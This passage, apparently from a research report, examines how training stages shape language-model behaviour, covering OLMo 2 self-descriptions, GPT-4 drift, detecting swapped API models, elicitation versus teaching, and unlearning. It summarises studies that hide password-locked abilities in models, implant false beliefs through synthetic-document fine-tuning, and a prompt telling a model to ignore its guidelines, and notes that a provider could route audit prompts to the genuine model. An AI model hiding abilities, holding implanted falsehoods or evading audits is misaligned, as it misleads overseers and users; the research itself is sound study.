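3. The released version, which adds reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark.

Šekrst ran the same 40 test items on 66 pretraining checkpoints (34 from a Pythia model and 32 from OLMo 2) and on the three post-training versions. Some items measured the probability of particular words. Another group used ten statements, mostly about inner life, each presented in five ways. These included asking a plain question such as "Are you conscious?", putting the question to a chatbot in a story, asking what had generated a quoted sentence, and telling the model beforehand that it had no inner life. She sampled each combination 25 times, producing 1,250 continuations per checkpoint and about 90,000 in all. She also counted phrases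 in two pretraining corpora and two post-training corpora.

The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, which stands in for OLMo 2's pretraining data. The rate is 2,664 per billion in the fine-tuning dialogues and 4,907 per billion in the preference data.

Šekrst found that OLMo 2 did not pick up the usual denial of feelings from the web during pretraining, although she had expected it to. She gave the model the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared six possible next words. At the end of pretraining, "access" had 96% of the probability and "feelings" had 0.1%. The share for "feelings" had stayed below 2% since soon after the start, through four trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning, on about 0.65 billion tokens, raised it to 25%.

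The free continuations fit this account. Pythia described itself as an AI in 62 of 42,500 continuations, and on inspection all 62 were accidental. The OLMo 2 base model did so in 765 of 40,000, but 74% of those were in the story about a chatbot. It could write a character that talked about being a machine, but it rarely wrote that way in reply to a plain question.

The table gives the results for the later stages. The last column shows the released model again, with raw text instead of its chat template.

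| Share of continuations | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | Released | Released, no template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks as an AI in the first person | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% | 5.2% |
| Says yes to a plain question | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% | 32.4% |
| Says no to a plain question | 41.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% | 36.0% |
| Says no after the prompt denies it an inner life | 53.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 48.8% |

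Supervised fine-tuning introduced the tendency to speak as an AI, and preference optimisation then halved the rate of "yes" answers to plain questions. The classifier looked for word patterns and counted almost any "no" in the text as a denial, so the base model's 41.2% doesn't mean it was already denying consciousness. Šekrst uses the base rates only for comparison.

The suppression also depended on the prompt's wording. The later training made the model's claims to be conscious rarer under one prompt, but much more common under another that told it to ignore its guidelines and say plainly whether it was conscious. Under that second prompt, the version after supervised fine-tuning claimed to be conscious in 3 of 25 samples, and the released version in 19 of 25. The samples are small, but the 95% intervals (4–30% and 57–89%) don't overlap.

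Most of the trained behaviour disappeared when the chat template was removed. Someone who compared the base model on raw text with the released model in its template would have attributed the whole difference to training, although most of it appears only inside the template. Even without the template, the post-trained versions spoke as an AI roughly three to four times as often as the base model, so training still had some effect. Raw text is an unusual input for a chat model, so this comparison can't completely separate the effect of training from that of format.

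These results also show why the training corpus ranks low as evidence. The phrase occurs 742 times in Dolma, but the base model didn't normally reply with it. "The original model" also has to mean a particular checkpoint, because OLMo 2 already spoke as an AI before preference optimisation but mostly did not before fine-tuning.

Šekrst caught one serious error because she had kept the generated text as well as the scores. Her script had classified most continuations by their first sentence alone. When she applied the rules to the whole stored text, 11,416 continuations that the script had labelled "other" matched one of the categories. However, the archive keeps only the first 300 characters of each continuation, so any doubts the model expressed later are lost.

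The trace covers models of 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, and all the post-training results come from a single one-billion-parameter model. Commercial assistants are far larger and go through much more post-training, so their developers may have introduced such statements at other stages. Dolma only approximates the text that OLMo 2 learned from. The preference data include both rejected and preferred answers, so the phrase's high count there doesn't show that anyone preferred it.

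### Had GPT-4 got worse?

Outsiders can't trace a commercial model this way, but in 2023 they briefly had something nearly as good as saved checkpoints, because OpenAI was offering the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 side by side. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave both versions the same tasks in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In the first release of the paper, one task was to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users who already believed that GPT-4 had declined took this as proof.

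Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither was really checking for divisors. The paper they were examining had also reported a decline in writing code, but it tested only whether the output would run exactly as given. The June version had started adding ordinary text around the code, so its output failed even when the code was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the paper had not shown a loss of capability.

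Chen and colleagues revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the later one. A model that always gives the same answer would score only 50% on this test, but a model could score about 84% by looking only at the last digit. The composites were drawn at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in 5 or an even digit. Calling those numbers composite and everything else prime would give the 84% score. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors to prevent this shortcut. The match doesn't prove that the March version relied on the last digit, but at least one of its mistakes is consistent with that. It used a correct method to test 4323 but wrongly stated that 3 doesn't divide it.

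The revised paper is more convincing about what did change. The prompts told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March and about four in June, usually just a yes or no. A second task was to count the "happy numbers" in a range, which are numbers that eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of the squares of their digits. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. Without the instruction to think step by step, though, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. The June version had mostly stopped following the instruction, and nobody established whether it could still have done the steps if a different prompt had got it to write them out. Chen and colleagues were right that the service had changed a great deal in three months, but this didn't show what the model could no longer do, as their critics argued.

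Chen and colleagues had published all their prompts and the models' answers, so both sides could argue from evidence. Users who relied on memory could not tell whether the model or their own perception of it had changed. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off, and suggested that OpenAI's lack of release notes might be the more important issue.

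### Checking which model answered

A log from a hosted model usually includes a model name, but the name only records what the provider claimed to be running. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 such services used across 187 academic papers. Of the 24 model endpoints they tested, 11 failed an identity check and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's own service for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84%, and the resellers' versions scored about 37%. A gap that large shows that a service doesn't reproduce the official model, but not which model is running instead. To identify the substitute, Zhang and colleagues looked for answers that matched a specific other model, and they treat a match as supporting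 evidence rather than proof.

An official name can also refer to more than one model. *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's identifiers, each of which always refers to one frozen version, with OpenAI names that describe a level of capability and may later point to a new checkpoint. Kaplan cites a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

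Several recent methods can detect such changes from outside. They build on *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which treats the problem as a statistical comparison of two samples. An auditor collects responses from two services, or from one service at two times, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

The cheapest version uses token probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, because servers process requests in batches and other people's requests affect the arithmetic. The method therefore averages over repeated requests and computes

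$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left| \bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)} \right|$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two samples and $m$ is the number of tokens. To judge whether $S$ is too large to be chance, the auditor shuffles the responses between the two samples many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large.

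In controlled tests, this could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect because it changed the weights much less. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four of these involved open-weight models, whose users might have assumed that the service would not change because the weights were published. None of the four providers they contacted confirmed a specific change, though one said it made changes regularly.

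Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model APIs, returned token probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model without them. They look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, but a tiny change in the weights is enough to break the tie, so that only one still appears. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, and eight changed. One provider's public changelog confirmed the clearest case, in which requests for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model had started going to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

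These tests can't show what changed, because new hardware or a software fault can trigger them even when the weights stay the same. Such faults can still affect users. Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure bugs that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks. A test for change also needs a sample from before the change, so anyone logging a hosted model's answers as a future baseline should save some of these test responses with them.

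Other methods try to establish whether a service is running the model it names. *KBF* (2026) uses the boundary between what a model knows and doesn't know as a fingerprint. It detected all 155 model substitutions in its test and raised no false alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Sixteen comparisons are too few to show that the false positive rate is low, since a test with a 17% rate would still raise no false alarm about one time in 20. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which deals with services running open-weight models, raises the problem that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. An audit is therefore safer if its prompts look like ordinary requests.

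### Keeping the old weights

The original weights would be more useful than any of these checks. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them, though a model's statements about itself are a different kind of evidence from its weights.

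Preserved weights help outsiders only if those outsiders can run them. Retirement normally ends public access to an Anthropic model. Claude Opus 3, which the company retired in January 2026, is an exception. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to it and researchers can request API access. The company has not promised this for other models, because the cost of serving old models grows with their number. In a dispute about what a retired model knew, the company under scrutiny may therefore be the only party able to rerun it.

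The promise also doesn't specifically cover intermediate checkpoints. To repeat the OLMo 2 trace on a Claude model, a researcher would need the versions from before and after each training stage, most of which were probably never public. To faithfully reproduce a past service, they would need the chat template, hidden instructions and sampling settings used at the time, as well as the weights.

Some of OpenAI's users have been campaigning to keep GPT-4o available, mostly because they like using it. Developers could still use its earliest version, dated May 2024, after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT, but the company scheduled that version's shutdown for 23 October 2026. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes one admirer's proposal that OpenAI publish the weights as an archive, without the training data or methods. Publishing the weights would also let anyone test claims about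 what GPT-4o knew or tended to say.

A developer may have good reason to destroy a model's weights, even though they are the best evidence of what the model knew. *On model weight preservation* considers a case in which a developer has to quickly shut down a model with severely dangerous abilities, such as building biological weapons. Keeping the weights might be reckless, because someone could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. If the developer destroyed them, investigators would have to rely on whatever logs and test results it had saved beforehand.

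## Did fine-tuning teach the model or bring out what it had?

Suppose the developer kept the original weights, so that anyone can run both the original model and the fine-tuned one. On a set of four-option questions, the original scores 25% and the fine-tuned model 95%. These scores don't show whether fine-tuning taught the model the subject or brought out knowledge it already had. A model that knew nothing about the subject would score about 25% by guessing, but so would a model that knew the subject well and always picked option A because nothing in the prompt had shown it how to answer.

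In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to have hidden abilities that a password reveals. Because the researchers built these abilities in, they know that testing a model without the password underestimates what it can do.

If both models start at 25% and end at 95%, the evidence has to come from what happened during fine-tuning. A model that already has an ability should need only a little training to show it, while a model that lacks it has to learn it from the training data.

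### Counting what the model had to learn

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a number of bits. They start from the loss on a single example,

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\log_2 p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the right answer $y$ to question $x$. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options has a loss of 2 bits. One that gives the right answer 93% has a loss of about 0.1 bit.

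The loss is also the length of the message needed to tell someone the answer, if that person has the same model. Imagine that Alice has the training questions with their answers, while Bob has only the questions and a copy of the original model. Alice sends the first answer in a code that gives short messages to the answers the model thinks likely. Both then train their copies on that answer, and Alice sends the second answer using the updated model. When she has finished, Bob has the same fine-tuned model as she does, and she has sent

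$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$$

bits, where $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model after training on the first $i-1$ examples. (MDL stands for minimum description length.) Each answer counts at its loss just before the model trains on it.

Some of those bits taught the model nothing general. Even the final model, $\theta^*$, isn't certain of its answers, and Alice would still need an average of $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ bits for each new question of the same kind. Subtracting that cost for $n$ questions gives the Excess Description Length:

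$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right].$$

Suppose two hypothetical models are fine-tuned on 1,000 four-option questions, and both start at 2 bits per question and end at 0.1. One stays at 2 bits for the first ten examples and then drops abruptly to 0.1, while the other falls steadily over all 1,000.

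| | Loss drops after ten examples | Loss falls steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of losses over 1,000 examples | 119 bits | about 1,050 bits |
| Final test loss × 1,000 | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| EDL | 19 bits | about 950 bits |
| EDL per example, had training stopped after 10 | 1.9 bits | 0.01 bits |
| EDL per example after 1,000 | 0.019 bits | 0.95 bits |

Ten answers with four options each carry at most 20 bits. That is far too little to specify the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so the model whose loss dropped suddenly must have already had most of the answers in its weights or found a simple rule that covers them. If the right option were always the longest one, a model could learn that from ten examples without knowing anything about the subject, and its EDL would be just as low. Donoway and colleagues accept that EDL doesn't measure how a model improved its predictions. Anyone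 who cites a low EDL as evidence of elicitation should first check the questions for shortcuts.

A low total also means little unless the model has improved a lot. If training had stopped after ten examples, the steady learner would have had an EDL of about 0.1 bits, far below the other model's 19, because it had barely begun to learn. Donoway and colleagues therefore also look at the trend. EDL per example should fall as the dataset grows in elicitation, but may rise for a while in teaching, partly because many skills have several components and a model can't do well on new questions until it has seen most of them. If a skill has 100 components and each example shows one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to see them all.

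Elicitation can take very few examples because they may only have to show which of its abilities the model should use. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one worked example is enough to show which kind of answer is wanted.

### Random labels and isolated facts

If the 1,000 questions have random answers instead of the right ones, a well-calibrated model starts at 2 bits per question. No training can bring its loss on new questions below that, because random answers have no pattern to learn. The sum of losses is about 2,000 bits and the final test loss times 1,000 is also about 2,000, so EDL is close to zero. With enough passes through the data the model may memorise every random answer, but this lowers neither term, because the sum counts each answer before the model has trained on it and the test loss comes from questions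 the model has never seen. If memorising makes the model overconfident on new questions, EDL can turn negative.

Isolated facts behave in much the same way. Suppose that a developer teaches a model the founding years of 1,000 invented football clubs. Learning one club's year doesn't help the model predict another's, so its loss on clubs outside the training set hardly changes after an early drop as it learns roughly what years to expect. EDL is therefore small, even though the model has learned 1,000 new facts. Donoway and colleagues designed EDL to count information that generalises, so it can't be used to find out whether a model already knew when the World Health Organization was founded.

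The figure can also understate a rare skill. A rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of the test questions adds only about 0.01 bits per example, even if that 1% is the part people are worried about. The answer format also distorts the figure. If the training answers all begin "The answer is", the first few examples teach the model those words, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. They also advise holding the training procedure fixed, since a different learning rate can change the result.

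All of this is theory and toy cases. Donoway and colleagues leave the experiments to a companion paper but preview its results, which cover Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In the most persuasive experiment, the researchers controlled what a model knew beforehand by first teaching it multiplication in operator notation. Training on a later task then changed from looking like teaching to looking like elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When they shuffled the labels at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, as predicted.

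*Bits That Count*, an empirical study that uses the same measure, reports that a single example carrying a few bits of information can often bring out a large fraction of a model's best performance if the model already has the ability. Teaching a model an ability it lacked to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning.

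Another approach limits how much information fine-tuning can add to the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters and recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the gap. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits, which is probably too few to store a whole new skill. The paper presents this approach only as a potential way to distinguish elicitation from teaching.

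### What the original model could reach

EDL currently covers only supervised fine-tuning, where every example comes with its answer. Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Nobody shows the model a solution, so there is no message from Alice to measure.

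Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, suggest judging training against the original model's accessible support, the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Without that limit, almost any behaviour would count, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any sequence of tokens, including a proof of any provable theorem. They call training elicitation if it only makes behaviours in this set more likely, and creation if it brings new behaviours within reach. Creation counts as teaching in this report, even if the model found the new behaviour by its own trial and error.

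They describe four situations:

| Where the behaviour lies | What the original model does | What it takes to make the behaviour reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Basin | Produces it under ordinary sampling | Examples or rewards that stabilise it |
| Tail | Produces it rarely, but often enough to turn up in many attempts | A reward or filter that picks out the rare successes |
| Behind a barrier | Fails to keep up a series of unlikely intermediate steps | Search, tools, or rewards for partial progress |
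| Unsupported | Never produces it | New information or a different model |

Rare behaviours in the tail cause the most confusion, because making them common can look like creating them. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. With that penalty, the ideal result of training is

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the original model's probability for response $y$, $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that the original model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and that a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With $\beta = 0.2$, the trained model solves it about 13% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it solves it about 96% of the time. A jump from 0.1% to 96% looks like a new ability, but all the formula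 did was multiply a probability that was already there. Had the original probability been zero, it would have stayed zero.

A tester can find out whether a behaviour was in the tail by giving the original model many more attempts, but the answer depends on how many, as it does with repeated questions about a fact. Li and Liu accept this and say that accessible support is a diagnostic idea with no single correct measure. A claim that the original model "could already do it" should therefore state the number of attempts allowed.

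### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on a large scale. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ each time,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

The ranking of two models can reverse as $k$ grows. On a test with two problems, for example, the base model might solve each 5% of the time, while the trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model averages 99.9% and the trained model only 50%.

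Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, in several model families including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The trained models solved more problems at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at $k=128$. In one training run, average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

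A model with 128 attempts may sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the successful answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On a benchmark of school mathematics, the base model gave at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. On the much harder AIME24 competition problems, it did so for five of six, leaving out an ambiguous case. The trained models did no better, with 23 of 25 and four of six. Results were similar in programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because the code has to pass a set of tests.

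They then measured how surprising the base model found the trained model's solutions, using perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = P(Y \mid x)^{-1/T}.$$

Here $P(Y \mid x)$ is the probability the base model gives to a whole solution $Y$, which is $T$ tokens long. A lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's more typical solutions. That fits the view that training made existing solutions more common, though the comparison used only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

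The overlap between the problems each model solved is better evidence of what the base model could already do than the average curves are. A base model could solve more problems overall and still miss some that the trained model had learned to solve. On AIME24, the problems the trained model solved were nearly a subset of those the base model solved. This is strong evidence that most of the gain on that benchmark came from eliciting abilities the base model already had. The few exceptions might be new abilities, or they might be problems the base model would have solved with more attempts.

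Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on long solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues found that the pass@k curve of a distilled seven-billion-parameter model stayed well above its base model's at every $k$ they tested. Distillation is supervised fine-tuning, so in this case the result was the opposite of the common idea that supervised training elicits and reinforcement learning discovers. Li and Liu explain that what a model can gain from examples depends on where the examples came from, so knowing whether training was supervised is of little help in predicting its effect.

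The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) states the opposite conclusion for training with a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones. The two conclusions needn't conflict. A reward for the final answer can't reinforce a solution that the model never produces, but easier problems might make the intermediate steps reliable enough for the full solution to appear. This would be crossing a barrier in Li and Liu's sense. They agree that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but credit the search, tools or feedback that come with it. For a fairer comparison, they propose comparing reinforcement learning with training on the original model's own successful attempts, selected by the same checker, rather than with the usual training on ordinary examples.

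Yue and colleagues tested particular training methods available in early 2025, and they leave open whether a fine-tuned model would eventually overtake the base model with much more training. It is also easy to overstate what the base model knew. If it solves a problem once in 128 attempts and can't tell which attempt was right, it can produce the solution, but hardly anyone would say it already knew how to solve the problem.

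### Was the fact new?

For facts, a tester can start with a novelty check, asking the original model about the facts before anyone trains it on them. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) did this with a collection of biomedical facts (for instance, which protein interacts with MRE11) and a collection of facts about academic publications. They asked six base models 1,000 randomly chosen questions from each collection. The models got 3.8–4.9% of the biomedical questions and 5.0–6.0% of the academic ones right, and Dai and colleagues concluded that the facts were new to the models.

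Before fine-tuning, the models already knew, or guessed, a few dozen of every 1,000 facts. If a fine-tuned model then answers 99% correctly, elicitation of facts it could already recall can account for only a small part of the gain across the whole collection. The comparison is much weaker evidence about any single fact, because that fact may be one of the few dozen. Dai and colleagues removed such cases from their later experiments for this reason. Some of the facts that the models missed may also have been in their weights.

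Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, looked for these hidden facts before training. They used the identifiers that medical databases assign to terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always gave its most probable answer, it got 22 of 800 identifiers right, or 2.8%. They then randomly sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the identifier as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right.

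Latent knowledge predicted how fast the model learned during fine-tuning. The model took an average of 2.9 passes through the training data to learn an identifier it had latent knowledge of, and 11.4 passes to learn one it didn't. Within the latent group, identifiers that had appeared in at least 10% of the samples took an average of 1.0 pass, and the rest took 3.4. In a statistical model that adjusted for how common the terms and identifiers were, the estimated rate of learning, averaged over all of training, was about 2.6 times as high with latent knowledge (2.72 in the detailed results).

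Fast learning during fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model already had a particular fact, though the inference might work as an average over many facts. This limits what a training log can show about an original model that no longer exists. The model also learned identifiers with more disease annotations faster, whether or not it had latent knowledge of them. Fifty samples can miss a fact that the model rarely produces, so the group without latent knowledge probably contained some facts that the model had encoded weakly.

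Facts left out of the training data give cleaner evidence. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also trained the model on 400 identifiers for gene-related terms and tested it on others. Of 379 left-out identifiers that the model had got wrong at first, it got 5.8% right at some point during the 20 passes, and it was more likely to do so for those it had latent knowledge of. The identifiers are seven-digit numbers, so they are hard to guess. The model had 20 chances at each and may have got some right by luck after coming close, but the most likely explanation for most is that fine-tuning brought out numbers the model had already stored.

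The two processes can also happen one after the other in a single training run. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* fine-tuned a model on an equal mixture of facts it had consistently got right beforehand and facts it had never got right. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the required answer format, and its accuracy on known facts held out of training peaked at 93%. Accuracy on those held-out facts then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. There was no such fall when the training data contained only known facts.

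The same experiment suggests a way to limit fine-tuning to elicitation. When the researchers updated only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, the model still got 94.6% of the known training facts right but learned only 1% of the new ones. If a model improves as much with this restriction as without it, the improvement probably didn't depend on new facts. The broad pattern was the same in several small models, but the restriction might not block new facts as completely in a much larger one.

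### Facts that the model can't have known

A surer way to rule out prior knowledge is to teach the model something false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted each of 24 false claims in a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. In their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, another model writes tens of thousands of documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat the claim as true. The researchers then trained the copy on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

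The original model needs testing even here. Some of the false claims were about events after its training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025. The original model's answers often agreed with these claims already. It can't have known something that didn't happen, but the researchers had started from surprising real events, so the false version was often the more plausible guess. A claimant who tested the original model on such a question and got an answer that matched the claim could easily mistake a good guess for knowledge.

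Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether the changed models believed the claims or merely repeated them. They tested this in three ways:

1. Does the model use the claim in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs?
2. Does it keep to the claim under pressure, including four rounds of argument with another model?
3. Do its activations represent the claim as they represent true statements?

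For most claims, the models fine-tuned on documents passed the first two tests. They kept to the claim even when told that someone had just fine-tuned them on something false and that they should answer from first principles. Longer reasoning also made little difference. In one case, a reasoning model wrote that 350°F was common advice but still answered 450°F, so the older fact was evidently still in its weights. Results were weakest for claims that contradict basic science. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text.

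Putting a false claim in the prompt, with no training, produced something much closer to repetition than to belief. The model used the claim in its work but often gave it up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to accept facts stated in its prompt, a method between prompting and document fine-tuning. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the resulting belief did not survive several turns of push-back and was weaker than belief from document fine-tuning.

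The probe results were less clear. After document fine-tuning, an ordinary truth probe generally classed the false claim as true and the correct statement as false. It did much the same when the claim was only in the prompt, so a "true" reading doesn't show that the belief is deep. Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe on a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. It detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Its successes don't prove that the model disbelieved the claims, because it may have picked up traces of the style of the documents, which used more words of surprise than ordinary web text does.

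If a changed model defends a claim, reasons with it and represents it as true, that does not show the model held the claim before fine-tuning. The claim about cakes met these standards, and the model had learned it only days or hours earlier. A researcher who probed only the changed model might also conclude that it had never known the correct temperature.

### Saying a fact and using it

Fine-tuning also often teaches more shallowly, so that a model can recall new facts but rarely combine them. Dai and colleagues trained models on short questions and answers, and the models then recalled 97–99.8% of the facts. On questions that required two of these facts together, they were right only 5–18% of the time. For example, a model that had learned that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3 had to name a drug that targets a gene expressed in the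 embryo.

The model already had the fact it needed for the missing step. Dai and colleagues copied the activation for the named subject from one layer of the model to another and let the run continue. With the layers that worked best, accuracy rose to 18–54%, although the copying added no new information. Because they chose the layers after seeing the results, these figures are an upper bound on what the method could recover. They argue that fine-tuning stored the facts in layers where the model could use them to answer direct questions but often couldn't use them in multi-step reasoning.

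What a model can do with a fact depends heavily on how it learned the fact, and much less clearly on when. Slocum and colleagues' models used implanted claims in distantly related calculations, and when the researchers compared training data, they found that the variety of the documents was a major reason. Whether a model can use a fact therefore doesn't establish whether it learned the fact recently.

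Fine-tuning can also stop a model from stating facts it still knows. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on a few hundred brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Some models saw reactions that expressed a belief that one is incapable, and others saw reactions to the same events that expressed the opposite belief. The "incapable" models were about three to six times as likely as the "capable" ones to say "I don't know" to factual questions that they could answer correctly. This comparison doesn't show how far either group had moved from the original model. But the training had nothing to do with the facts in question, and anyone who counted each "I don't know" as a missing fact would have wrongly concluded that fine-tuning had erased knowledge.

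## Does an unlearned model still hold the knowledge?

A model that stops giving the right answer after unlearning may have lost the fact (removal), or it may still hold the fact but no longer output it (suppression). The difference matters most when other people can download the weights, because further training, even on harmless data, may bring suppressed knowledge back.

### What removal requires

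Deeb and Roger's criterion, which the World Health Organization example introduced earlier, is that the unlearned weights and the answer should have zero mutual information: $I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$. Suppose that 1948 and 1949 were equally likely beforehand, so that the answer is worth one bit. If some procedure applied to the unlearned weights gives the right year with probability $p$, then

$$I(U(\theta), Y) \ge 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

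At $p = 0.5$ the procedure does no better than chance and the bound is zero. At $p = 0.9$ the weights must contain at least 0.53 bits about the answer. The bound is also 0.53 bits at $p = 0.1$, because anyone who knew the procedure was usually wrong could pick the other year.

A method that trains the model to say 1949 therefore doesn't meet the criterion. If the WHO had been founded in 1949, the same method would have trained the model to say 1948, so the weights still depend on the true date.

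Testers can't rerun history with a different founding date, so they use accuracy over many questions as an approximation. High accuracy shows that the information is still in the model. Chance-level accuracy is weaker evidence that it is gone, because it shows only that one method of extracting it failed.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

An obvious test is to train the unlearned model on the forgotten facts again and see how quickly it recovers them. But the training may simply teach the facts, and it is hard to say how quickly a model that had never known them would have learned them. Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by never training on the facts they test:

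1. Collect facts that the original model knows and that don't help anyone guess each other. Knowing that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975, for example, is no help in dating the release of Pac-Man.
2. Split them into five equal groups. Four groups together form the training set, T, and the fifth is the validation set, V.
3. Unlearn all the facts, in both T and V.
4. Train the unlearned model on T.
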